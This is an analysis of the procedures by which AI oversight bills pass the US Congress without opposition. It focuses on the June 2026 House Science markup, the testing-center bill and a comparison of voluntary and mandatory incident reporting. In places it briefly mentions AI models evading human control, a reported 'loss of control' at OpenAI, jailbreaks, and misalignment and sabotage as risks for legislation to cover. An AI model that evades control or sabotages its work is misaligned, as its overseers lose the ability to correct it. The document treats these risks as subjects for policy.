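# AI safety measures that can pass the US Congress without a fight, and what they lead to

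## How Congress passes bills that nobody contests

The United States has no single federal statute on artificial intelligence. Since 2020 Congress has enacted well over a hundred short AI provisions, most of them inside laws about something else. Members also introduce many free-standing AI bills, but most never come to a vote. The ones that pass tend to be those that hardly anyone in either party objects to, which has little to do with how much they would achieve.

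The route a bill takes through Congress determines how many opponents it can have and still pass. Procedure therefore partly determines which AI measures can pass without a fight, and what those measures lead to. Once passed, they may help the government towards stronger oversight of AI, for instance by giving an agency staff and experience it lacked. They may also take the place of stronger oversight, because Congress and the public think the matter is settled.

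### Oversight in small steps

An AI oversight provision is a piece of law that lets a public body find out what AI systems do, or that sets conditions on how people build, buy or use them. Many AI provisions do neither. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, a survey of enacted AI provisions by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, describes one from the defense authorization for fiscal 2024 (the annual law that sets policy and spending levels for the military). In that provision, Congress told the Defense Department to design a pilot program that would use AI to improve aerial refueling.

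In the defense authorization for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Defense Department to notify congressional committees in writing within 30 days whenever it waives its own policy on autonomous weapons. This oversight is modest. The committees learn what weapon the waiver covers, why the department granted it and how long it should last, but the department does not need their permission.

The waiver notice is also a good example of incremental legislation, or lawmaking in small, separate steps instead of one comprehensive statute. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on using the defense authorization to make AI policy, traces the earlier steps. The Pentagon policy at issue is Directive 3000.09, which calls for weapons that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the fiscal 2024 law, Congress required a briefing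 within 30 days of any change to the directive. A year later it required annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. The year after that, it added the waiver notice.

Lawmakers have practical reasons to work this way. A narrow measure affects fewer industries and involves fewer committees, so it meets less opposition. Statutes are also slow to amend, while AI changes quickly. In section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 law, Congress ordered the Defense Department to build an assessment framework for its AI models but set no performance thresholds. Basumallik and colleagues accept that a threshold written into law might soon be out of date and hard to adjust. They are less comfortable with Congress leaving terms such as "governance structures" undefined, because this gives the department wide discretion and will make it hard for the committees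 to tell whether the work is going well.

### Committee markup

A bill normally goes first to the committee that handles its subject. The chair decides whether to schedule a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on it, and can stall a bill by not scheduling one. Staff from the two parties negotiate many of the changes before the markup.

The Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025) covers the 681 measures that the House took up in 2023 and 2024 under its fast procedure for agreed bills. Half of them (343) reached the floor with wording that differed from the version introduced. Committees had voted to send 506 of the 681 (74%) to the floor. A committee vote helps but is not required, because the fast procedure also waives the rule that a committee must first file a written report. Leaders can therefore bring up a bill that its committee never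 voted on.

### Suspension of the rules in the House

The fast procedure is suspension of the rules. The committee chair and the majority party's leaders agree to put a bill on the week's suspension list. A member then makes a single motion to suspend the House's rules and pass the bill. Debate can last 40 minutes, split evenly between two managers, usually one from each party, but in 2023 and 2024 it averaged about 12 minutes. Nobody can offer an amendment on the floor, so members vote on the bill as its managers wrote it. The presiding officer calls for a voice vote, which decides the matter unless somebody insists on a recorded vote. Of the 681 measures, 447 passed by voice vote.

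This faster procedure requires the votes of two-thirds of the members voting, or 290 if all 435 vote, instead of a simple majority. Neither party holds close to 290 seats, so a bill on the suspension list needs support from a large part of both parties, and leaders rarely schedule one unless they are fairly sure of the result. Nine of the 681 motions in 2023 and 2024 failed. Leaders can bring a defeated bill back under a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate for one bill and lets it pass by simple majority. They did so for one of the nine.

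The suspension list in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Text of Bills for the Week of Dec. 7, 2026* (2026) includes several post-office namings, a veterans' clinic in Las Cruces, two bills on the health of pilots and others in aviation, and a bill on resilient supply chains. Small AI measures are considered alongside bills like these.

The 681 measures considered under suspension made up 66% of everything the House took up in those two years. Special rules accounted for 16%, and unanimous consent, under which the House acts because no member present objects, for 4%. Nearly all the rest was business that the House's rules already put ahead of other bills. Of the minority-sponsored measures that reached the floor, 87% came up under suspension and none under a special rule. The House Science Committee oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department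 agency that writes technical standards, and all of the committee's measures that reached the floor came up under suspension. A bill about testing AI models would typically start in that committee, so it would probably need the two-thirds vote that suspension requires.

Most laws also start under suspension. Of the measures first considered that way in 2023 and 2024, 261 became law. That is 95% of the 274 laws counted for that Congress by Wallach, of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. No other Congress since the Civil War has passed so few.

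The figure needs some care, because bills passed under suspension are not always uncontested. Wallach notes that the Republican majority kept splitting on procedural votes, which pushed its leaders to use suspension for bills they would otherwise have brought up under special rules. The Congressional Research Service records that in March 2024 the House used suspension to pass a package of annual spending bills by 286 to 134, six votes more than the 280 it needed. Republicans held the majority, but they voted against the package by 112 to 101. The package counts among the 261 because it was added to a bill that had nothing to do with spending when the House first took it up. Using suspension for big spending bills was unusual, but heavy use of the procedure is normal. The service found no significant difference between its figures for 2023 and 2024 and those for the four Congresses before.

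### Unanimous consent in the Senate

The Senate passes most of its uncontested bills by unanimous consent, which means without a recorded vote and only if no senator objects. When a committee has cleared a bill and its sponsor wants it passed, the two party leaderships informally check for objections by sending a message to every senator's office, known on Capitol Hill as the hotline. The message names the bill and any agreed amendment and sets a deadline for objections. If none arrives, a senator asks for unanimous consent to pass the bill, often late in the day in a nearly empty chamber. If the presiding officer hears no objection, the bill passes.

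A senator who means to object to a bill tells the party leader in advance, which is called a hold. To get around it, the leader would have to move to take up the bill in the ordinary way, find 60 votes to end debate, and use several days of floor time. Leaders will do this for the annual defense bill or a large spending package, but seldom for a bill that gives a testing center a few more staff. So in practice one objection out of 100 is enough to stop a small bill in the Senate, while 143 opponents out of 430 are too few to stop one in the House.

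The table shows this difference across three Congresses. The figures for the latest come from the Congressional Research Service, those for the one before from Hudiburg (2025), who writes these studies for the service, and those for 2019 and 2020 from the service's *Suspension of the Rules*.

| Congress | House bills first considered under suspension | Of these, bills the Senate passed | All suspension measures signed into law |
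|---|---|---|---|
| 116th (2019–2020) | 645 | 178 (28%) | 256 |
| 117th (2021–2022) | 607 | 175 (29%) | 318 |
| 118th (2023–2024) | 545 | 172 (32%) | 261 |

(The last column is larger than the one before it because it includes Senate bills that the House cleared under suspension.)

Across the six years, the Senate passed 525 of 1,797 such bills, or 29%. In the latest of the three Congresses, the House passed all but eight of its 545, so almost all the bills that failed to get through stopped in the Senate. A House bill with support from both parties had a little less than a one-in-three chance of becoming law under its own number. The figures do not separate bills that a senator blocked from bills that the Senate never got to or passed over in favor of its own version.

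### Riding on a must-pass bill

Some of the bills in the missing 71% became law anyway, inside other bills. The usual way to score legislators is to count the bills they sponsored that became law. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) also counts "hitchhiker" bills, which Congress enacted as provisions of other bills, and uses machine learning to trace them. With these included, Congress looks more productive, less partisan, and less dominated by senior members than it does under the standard count. The paper also finds that more Senate bills become law as hitchhikers on House laws than on their own.

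Casas, Denny and Wilkerson's count was probably low, at least at first. In *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, an account of their preliminary findings, they noted that they had not yet considered bills that were enacted as part of other bills in a later Congress, or bills of which Congress enacted only a part. Often a sponsor introduces a small AI bill that doesn't pass, and two years later Congress enacts a section of it in another member's bill.

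The best way to pass a measure without a fight is to attach it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress enacts every year or nearly so. The standard example is the annual defense authorization. The Senate Armed Services Committee described its fiscal 2027 version as the 66th annual bill in the series. Each chamber's armed services committee drafts and marks up a version, and members attach their own provisions. Each chamber may add more on the floor. The leaders of the two committees then merge the versions into one compromise text, and both chambers vote on it. A member who dislikes one section out of hundreds usually does not vote against the whole defense bill over it.

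Major programs can start as amendments to the defense authorization bill. Basumallik and colleagues point to the Nunn-Lugar program, which began as a proposed amendment and under which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons.

An attached measure still needs agreement, but from a small group of negotiators rather than 100 senators. The negotiators want the bill to pass, so they have a motive to drop anything that might sink it. A determined faction can therefore still block a measure at this stage, though a single objector cannot. In late 2025, President Trump and leading Republicans in Congress backed a proposal to override state AI laws. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that the negotiators left it out of the fiscal 2026 text after strong resistance from both parties. Other AI and cybersecurity provisions stayed in.

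### How many AI provisions Congress has enacted

The most useful count by route comes from AGORA, the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection of AI laws and policies. Each "document" in AGORA is either an entire law or an AI-focused portion of a longer one. The collection holds 147 documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111, or about three-quarters, came from the five defense authorizations enacted in that period. The other 36 came from 19 laws, some of which deal mainly with AI, while the rest touch on it as part of another subject, such as energy conservation or airport operations.

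Congress even used a defense bill to define AI in federal law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the definition is in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which was a division of the defense authorization for fiscal 2021.

The count of 147 overstates how much Congress has governed AI. The most common field of application is military and public safety, and many of the documents promote the use of AI. For example, a section of the fiscal 2023 law directs the Director of National Intelligence to draft a policy to spread AI tools that need no programming. The Emerging Technology Observatory also coded each document for incentives to comply, but so few had any that it left the category out of its analysis. In the second half of the study, it concluded that Congress is in the early days of governing AI, which seems right and even a little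 generous.

The defense authorization for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, added more AI provisions. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists 37 AI-related sections in it, while Basumallik and colleagues count "nearly two dozen" provisions. The two counts probably differ in what they include, since that year's act also absorbed the authorizations for the State Department and the intelligence agencies. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, judges that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has taken place through defense authorizations.

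Much of what passed through this channel concerned the adoption of AI, such as pilot programs that use it to maintain ground vehicles and a task force on secure computing environments where staff can experiment with it. Several sections provided oversight, though nearly always of the government's own systems. Congress told the intelligence agencies to track the safety and lawfulness of the AI they buy or build, and to adopt testing standards that vary with risk. It told the Defense Department to write security standards for AI contractors. Section 1535 created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defense officials, who must plan for advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence, commonly understood as AI that could do most human intellectual work. The committee has to meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027,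 but it received no dedicated staff or budget.

The strongest of these provisions target China. Congress gave the Defense Department 30 days to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from its systems. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the same bill, empowered the Treasury to prohibit Americans from investing in certain AI and semiconductor ventures with links to China and other countries of concern, with civil penalties for violations. It also authorized $150 million a year for two years for this purpose, which Kraus estimates is about nine times the annual sum the Treasury had requested in early 2024 to set up such a program. An authorization permits spending up to a set level, but the money has to come from a separate appropriation. Uncontested bills can therefore carry binding rules, penalties and large authorizations, but they have done so where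 the target was a foreign rival, and this body of law places few if any comparable safety duties on American AI companies.

### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

The latest defense bill has met more opposition than earlier ones, which matters to anyone relying on it to carry other measures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, and its senior Democrat, Adam Smith, released draft proposals together on 26 May 2026, as usual. By July the two parties were divided over the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 to 212, and that Smith argued any vote for defense spending had become a vote for the war. Under suspension, the bill would have needed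 286 of those 428 votes. Republican leaders had also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed bill on voter identification, before the text went to the Senate. Must-pass bills attract disputed measures for the same reason that they attract small AI provisions.

The July dispute was not about AI. The Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had added a provision to keep humans in charge of the use of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September on a later attempt to use the bill to exempt AI from parts of competition law. Advocates outside Congress also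 tried to influence the bill, including the Center for American Progress, whose *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asked for safety and ethical limits on military systems.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a compromise text dated 8 December 2026, again includes whole bills from other fields, including a water resources act and the Fix Our Forests Act, alongside the authorizations for the State Department and the intelligence agencies. In its title on research and testing, one section names AI in its heading. Section 234 creates a pilot program on automated tools for data security in AI systems, which would test security software rather than oversee the companies that build the models. Oversight provisions are more likely to appear in other titles, though. The fiscal 2026 law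 put the notice of autonomous-weapons waivers in its tenth title, and the assessment framework and the steering committee in its fifteenth.

Congress's other year-end vehicle was a spending bill of the same date, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026). It extends stopgap funding to 19 March 2027 and includes an act against discrimination in organ transplants, but it has no division for AI. Bills not enacted by the end of the 119th Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors who miss both vehicles will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where the next must-pass bill will be tied to the March funding deadline.

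## How a bill's text is cut back until nobody objects

Before a bill reaches the floor, sponsors who want it to pass by suspension and unanimous consent have to drop whatever might draw an objection. Most of the cutting therefore happens in committee, or among staff in the days before the committee meets. The House Science Committee's markup of 25 June 2026 is well documented because each party published its own list of the amendments to the ten AI bills the committee handled that day.

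### The votes of 25 June 2026

The committee approved all ten bills, eight of them with no vote against. The tallies come from the House Science Committee's own record.

| Bill | Subject | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | A basis in statute for CAISI | 29–0 |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | Voluntary reporting of flaws in AI systems | 29–0 |
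| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) | Shared computing power and data for researchers | 29–0 |
| AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act (H.R. 9341) | Federal data for training AI | 29–0 |
| NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 5351) | AI scholarships and training | 33–0 |
| READ AI Models Act (H.R. 6461) | Templates for documenting AI models | 35–0 |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 8893) | Detection and labeling of AI-generated content | 35–0 |
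| Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334) | Training for people who build and evaluate AI | 35–0 |
| LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584) | AI literacy in schools | 34–1 |
| Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act (H.R. 9372) | Data centers' energy and water use | 34–1 |

CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST office that tests advanced AI models. It was called the AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration. NSF is the National Science Foundation, which funds research and science education.

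Members cast 324 votes on the ten bills, and only two were noes. Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, opposed the school literacy bill, and Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, opposed the data-center bill. Neither commented on his vote at the markup, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

At least six of the 2026 bills had forerunners among ten AI bills that the same committee approved in 2024, also under a Republican chair. It approved nine at one meeting in September, which Tech Policy Press transcribed in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, and the tenth two weeks later. The sponsors of the 2026 versions therefore already had a fair idea of what both parties would accept.

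### Texts settled before the meeting

Jay Obernolte of California introduced the CAISI bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June, with three other Republicans and one Democrat as cosponsors. A week later, the committee took up a different text, dated 22 June.

That second text was an amendment in the nature of a substitute, which replaces everything in a bill after its opening line. Members offered substitutes for eight of the ten bills and adopted all eight by voice vote. Democrats, the minority party, offered five of them. The committee's record describes each substitute as making "conforming and technical changes". Sponsors usually use a substitute to make changes that staff on both sides have already agreed to, so most of the bargaining was probably over by the time members spoke.

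Members then offered 20 more amendments. The committee adopted 11 by voice vote and defeated two on recorded votes, and sponsors withdrew the other seven. The withdrawn amendments best show what a sponsor gives up to keep a bill uncontested.

### Money and experts for the testing center

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, at least double what Congress appropriated for the center in fiscal 2026. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" for the work the center would have to do and offered an amendment raising it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much the center would need.

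The chair, Brian Babin of Texas, also favored a higher figure, but Roll Call quotes him as wanting to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million, according to FedScoop. The committee still reported the bill with $20 million, though its sponsor, the chair and the senior Democrat all wanted more. Babin's remark suggests that he expected objections later, on the House floor or in the Senate.

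If each legislator supports any bill they prefer to no bill, a figure that none of the leading members preferred can win 29 to 0. A committee that needs only a majority can write any text that most of its members prefer to no bill, but a bill that must later pass the Senate by unanimous consent needs a text that all 100 senators can at least tolerate. Each additional person whose consent the sponsors need can narrow the range of acceptable texts but never widen it. The $20 million may therefore be the largest sum the sponsors thought safe, rather than the sum they thought right.

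Obernolte offered a second amendment, on staff. The substitute would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 scientists and engineers for the center outside the ordinary federal rules on appointments and pay, with no limit on ordinary hires. Obernolte wanted to remove the cap of 15, but he withdrew this amendment too, again saying that the right number was not yet clear.

FedScoop reported that after the markup, Obernolte cited OpenAI's disclosure of a "loss of control", and the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face that followed, as evidence that the center's work was urgent. An incident like that might raise the sum that nobody objects to, because the argument that the right sum is unknown is weaker once members can point to a particular failure.

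### What Democrats withdrew, lost or never offered

Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, the only Democrat among the CAISI bill's original cosponsors, withdrew an amendment that would have added child-safety assessments. Three more Democrats withdrew amendments to the bill on AI-generated content. Lofgren's would have added a pilot program on standards for disclosure to users, April McClain Delaney's dealt with checking users' ages while protecting their privacy, and George Whitesides's dealt with sharing screen-time data so that parental controls work across devices.

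The committee's record gives no reasons for these withdrawals, but jurisdiction is a plausible one. The House Energy and Commerce Committee handles most consumer protection, so a Science Committee bill that covers the subject may have to go there as well, where another chair could stall it. Members who wanted a quick floor vote would have had reason to keep such subjects out, whatever they thought of them.

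Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned an amendment to the data-center bill that would have NIST look at how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She told the committee that "the majority threatened to pull the bill if I even offered this amendment", and that she did not know whether Babin or staff had made the decision. According to Roll Call, Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that nobody should assume the committee would consider an idea just because a member offered it. Rivas did not offer the amendment, and the bill passed 34 to 1.

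The threat presumably worked because Democrats wanted the bill. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, had offered its substitute text. Rivas also gave up an amendment to the school literacy bill, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. The majority's record mentions neither of her amendments, so it shows no sign of a dispute over data centers.

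The committee did adopt Obernolte's amendment to the data-center bill by voice vote. The amendment directs the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, to assess liquid cooling for AI computing clusters. That study would mainly interest engineers and federal purchasers, whereas people opposing a data center in their town could have cited the findings of the study Rivas sought.

Both defeated amendments were to the NSF education bill. Foushee proposed to codify an NSF program called EXPANDAI, and Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposed up to eight centers of AI excellence at community colleges and technical schools. The committee's record shows a recorded vote on only these two amendments.

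### What went in by voice vote

Democrats offered nine of the 11 amendments that the committee adopted by voice vote, and three of those nine went into the CAISI bill. Bill Foster of Illinois added standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Foushee added research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Whitesides added a duty to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI.

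AI that speeds up its own development is among the things that worry safety researchers most, yet the committee accepted an amendment on it without counting votes. The amendments were easy to accept because each one gives the center another thing to study, without placing new obligations on companies or providing new money.

The center's list of duties grew by at least three items on 25 June, while its authorization stayed at $20 million and its expert cap at 15. Obernolte had already argued that the center would have too many responsibilities for that budget. People rarely object to giving an agency another task, but they might object to giving it more money or staff, so amending a bill until nobody objects can leave the agency with more work than its funding covers.

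Similar additions would require NIST to keep its data guidelines consistent with privacy statutes, and would have the workforce bill support independent testing of AI and research on how AI affects workers and the economy. Webster, who later cast one of the two no votes, added a provision barring foreign countries of concern from taking part in the model documentation pilot.

### What the uncontested texts have in common

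The ten bills place almost all their duties on federal agencies. Companies could choose whether to follow the guidelines, fill in the documentation templates and report flaws. Under the CAISI substitute, a developer could enter a voluntary agreement to have its systems tested. The government would keep what the company shared out of public records and could not release it without the company's consent.

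The same was true two years earlier. The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) covers five AI bills from the September 2024 package, four of them forerunners of bills in the 2026 group. The office found that none of the five contained a mandate on private companies or on state, local or tribal governments. None would change direct spending, which is money spent without an annual appropriation, so the budget rules that call for offsetting savings did not apply. Such bills give companies little reason to lobby against them and budget hawks little to attack.

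All ten bills also rely on existing agencies that do not regulate, assigning work to NIST, NSF or both. The CREATE AI Act, for example, directs NSF to establish a research resource that the agency has led as a pilot since 2024. Republicans treated the lack of regulatory power as a selling point. *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, from the House Science Committee's majority, highlights in its summary of the CAISI bill that the center would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority.

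These measures are also cheap. The CAISI bill's $20 million a year is small by federal standards, and the flaw-reporting bill doesn't specify an amount. Several measures are temporary. The CAISI section would expire five years after enactment, and the documentation scheme is a pilot.

The bills contain almost nothing on state law, with one exception. The CAISI substitute would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information that a company gives the center to regulate the company's related activities. States could still regulate the same conduct using evidence obtained in other ways, so the provision falls far short of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. It limits the states slightly, and both parties accepted it.

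A broader bill from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would also authorize CAISI, but it would impose duties on developers and preempt state AI laws as well. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it drew immediate criticism from both sides, with Democrats objecting to the preemption and Republicans to the regulation. Obernolte's narrower measure, which left out the contested parts, received a unanimous vote.

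This pattern arises partly because the Science Committee oversees NIST and NSF, so bills written there tend to assign work to one of those agencies. The ten bills cannot show whether members elsewhere in Congress would accept a binding rule, though the DeepSeek ban suggests they would when the target is a foreign rival.

### Voluntary and mandatory reporting compared

On the day of the markup, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on a subject similar to that of the flaw-reporting bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, would require some developers to report incidents. The table's flaw-reporting column draws on the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026).

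| | Flaw reporting (H.R. 9333) | Incident reporting (H.R. 9477) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone who chooses to | Developers of models that the Commerce Secretary designates as posing significant risks |
| What they report | Flaws that allow a breach of safety or security policy, whether or not harm follows | Listed events and capabilities, such as evading human control, theft of a model's weights, or serious help with weapons |
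| Deadline | None | Seven days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way |
| Penalty for silence | None | Up to $2 million per violation, with each day a separate offense |
| Government's powers | Convene experts, run a database, write guidance | Subpoena witnesses, inspect records, refer cases to the Attorney General |
| Committee action | Reported 29–0 | Referral to Energy and Commerce only, as of July 2026 |

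(A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who has them can run it.)

The voluntary bill is broader in some respects. Its definition of a flaw includes behavior that has harmed nobody, and outside researchers could file reports as well as companies. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, modeled it on a system that works for ordinary software. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the office of Rep. Deborah Ross, cites the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs and organizations around the world use to find and fix security holes. People who discover software bugs often want to tell others, and a shared database with common definitions makes that easier.

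The scheme is weakest when a developer has something to hide. A company that lost control of its model could damage its reputation and legal position by reporting the failure, and H.R. 9333 would let it stay quiet. For actual incidents, as opposed to flaws, NIST would only bring people together to consider a voluntary tracking process and assess whether one would be useful and worth its cost. It would have to report to Congress within three years. The bill's title is also milder than that of its 2024 forerunner, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which the committee approved by voice vote, according to Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024).

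Moran had also narrowed the bill himself. Under the bill, prosecutors and plaintiffs could not use a company's report as evidence against it, and no government could use the information to regulate the company, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger. He also limited the bill to incident reporting. According to PYMNTS, citing Reuters, he believed this could attract more bipartisan support than putting the reporting duty in a broad framework. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) nonetheless lists him as the only sponsor.

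Both approaches cover AI that does AI research. Whitesides's amendment, which the committee adopted without objection, would have CAISI follow trends in this area. Moran's bill would require a developer to report within seven days if one of its designated models showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up the development of advanced AI, and if the developer believed this could have serious consequences for national security or public safety. Members of both parties were willing to let the government study the problem, but nobody had joined Moran in requiring companies to report it.

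The comparison has limits. Moran's bill was brand new and went to a different committee, while Ross had been working on hers since 2024. No committee voted on H.R. 9477, so there is no count of its opponents, and a lack of cosponsors in the first weeks may simply mean that its sponsor had not yet looked for any. Still, all ten bills of 25 June lack the features that would make the duty effective, such as the deadline, the fine and the subpoena.

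### What a unanimous vote measures

A vote of 29 to 0 can happen because the members agree on what the law should be, or because a chair kept every divisive question from coming to a vote, so that members could choose only between the remaining text and no bill. Political scientists call this power negative agenda control. The final tally is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence from before the vote.

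There was real agreement on 25 June. Democrats offered most of the substitutes and most of the successful amendments, and some later claimed credit. Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) quotes her as proud to have advanced measures on testing frontier AI and on data centers' "real energy and water impacts". Babin presented the same package as a step towards securing American leadership in AI. Bills are easier to agree on when both parties can promote them to their own voters.

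Republicans also controlled which proposals were considered. In Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), Lofgren welcomed the bills but complained that Republicans had voted down Democratic priorities or "completely barred" them from consideration, and that the alternative was to lose a whole bill. She named data centers, community colleges and young people's exposure to AI, which closely match the subjects of the amendments that were withdrawn, never offered or defeated. As ranking member, Lofgren had reason to describe the process harshly, but Rivas had made the same charge in open session, and Babin did not deny it in his reported answer.

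Agenda control over the minority is only part of the explanation, because Obernolte, the bill's sponsor and a member of the majority, also withdrew amendments. He and Babin seem to have been trying to avoid objections from people outside the room. Two members in the room still voted no, and members sometimes dissent without giving a reason, which makes it hard for sponsors to know what to cut.

The shared features are also not enough to protect a proposal. Lofgren withdrew her pilot on disclosure to users, which appears to match a bill she had introduced the day before. Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren Introduces Legislation Aimed at Improving AI Labeling Practices* (2026) describes a voluntary program at NIST to evaluate when companies should tell people they are dealing with an AI system. The EXPANDAI amendment also relied on an existing non-regulatory agency and put no duty on companies,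 but it lost on a recorded vote.

The same committee had approved a measure much like EXPANDAI, the Expanding AI Voices Act, in September 2024. Under that act, according to the Congressional Budget Office, NSF would make awards to broaden participation in AI research among historically underrepresented groups. Foushee's amendment appears to concern the same program. Republicans controlled the committee both times. The most likely explanation for the change is that by 2026 programs for underrepresented groups had come to divide the parties nationally, so a once uncontested proposal could draw objections even if its text had not changed.

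Early support from both parties doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass either. The FRONTIER Act, a federal oversight bill that includes mandatory reporting, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee after its referral on 23 July. A bill's sponsors already agree on it, but they do not decide whether it gets a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that even the June bills, which had their chair's approval, were still waiting for a floor vote in mid-September.

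## Measures that add government knowledge, staff and voluntary standards

Almost all the duties in the June bills fall on federal agencies, but some instructions are firmer than others. Officials must act where a bill says "shall" and can choose whether to act where it says "may". If a duty is "subject to the availability of appropriations", the agency can wait until Congress provides the money.

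The table compares the five bills of June 2026 that bear most directly on oversight, as the House Science Committee's substitute texts had them.

| Bill | What the agency does | Deadlines | Money | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Commerce must establish the testing center at NIST | 60 days; three months to appoint a director | $20 million a year authorized | Five years after enactment |
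| CREATE AI Act | NSF must set up a research resource if it judges the pilot successful | None | No sum named | No end date |
| READ AI Models Act | NIST must run a pilot to write a documentation template | None to start; report within 12 months of starting | Only if Congress appropriates it | No end date |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | NIST must support research and may set up task forces | None for the research | No sum named; task forces may not draw on other NIST programs | End of 2032 |
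| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | NIST must run a voluntary reporting program with a database | Report to Congress within three years | No sum named | No end date |

None of the five texts specifies a consequence for missing a deadline. Congress would have to respond as usual, through hearings, letters and the next budget.

### The testing center

CAISI already exists, so the 60-day deadline for establishing it would be easy to meet. The bill matters more because it would protect the center from being closed by executive decision. The center survived the change of administration in 2025, but its name and mission statement changed. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte wanted a statute to make its work permanent. Under the bill, a Commerce Secretary who wanted to close the center would need Congress to change the law, but this protection would lapse after five years. The bill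 would also rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials.

The center's director would have 180 days to publish a definition of "covered" AI systems, working with intelligence, cybersecurity and White House science officials. Most of the center's duties would apply only to these systems. The center would evaluate them for risks to national and economic security, including the risk that they help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would also examine how well developers protect their models against tampering, theft and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries.

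The center could probably test a released model without the developer's help, since it could buy access or download the weights. To test an unreleased model, it would need a voluntary agreement, which the company could decline to sign. The bill gives it no power to demand a model, inspect a laboratory or delay a release. The government's current testing has the same weakness. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the National Security Agency was taking a key role in a new voluntary testing program, and that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

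The bill's list of threats mostly concerns people who attack or misuse a model, and does not mention models that act against their developers' intentions. Foushee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which she withdrew, would have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" as well as child safety. The center could still study misalignment and sabotage, because its director may take any other action needed for its general task of measuring risk, but a director under pressure to do less could leave them out. The committee did adopt Whitesides's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which adds automated AI research to the evaluations that companies agree to, but only "as considered practicable and appropriate".

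The confidentiality rules encourage voluntary access, because a company is more likely to hand over an unreleased model if competitors cannot obtain the results through a records request and regulators cannot use them against it. But the same protection would apply even if the center found that the model gave serious help with a biological weapon. The center could warn other parts of government, and Congress could respond with a new law, but the finding would not trigger any existing rule.

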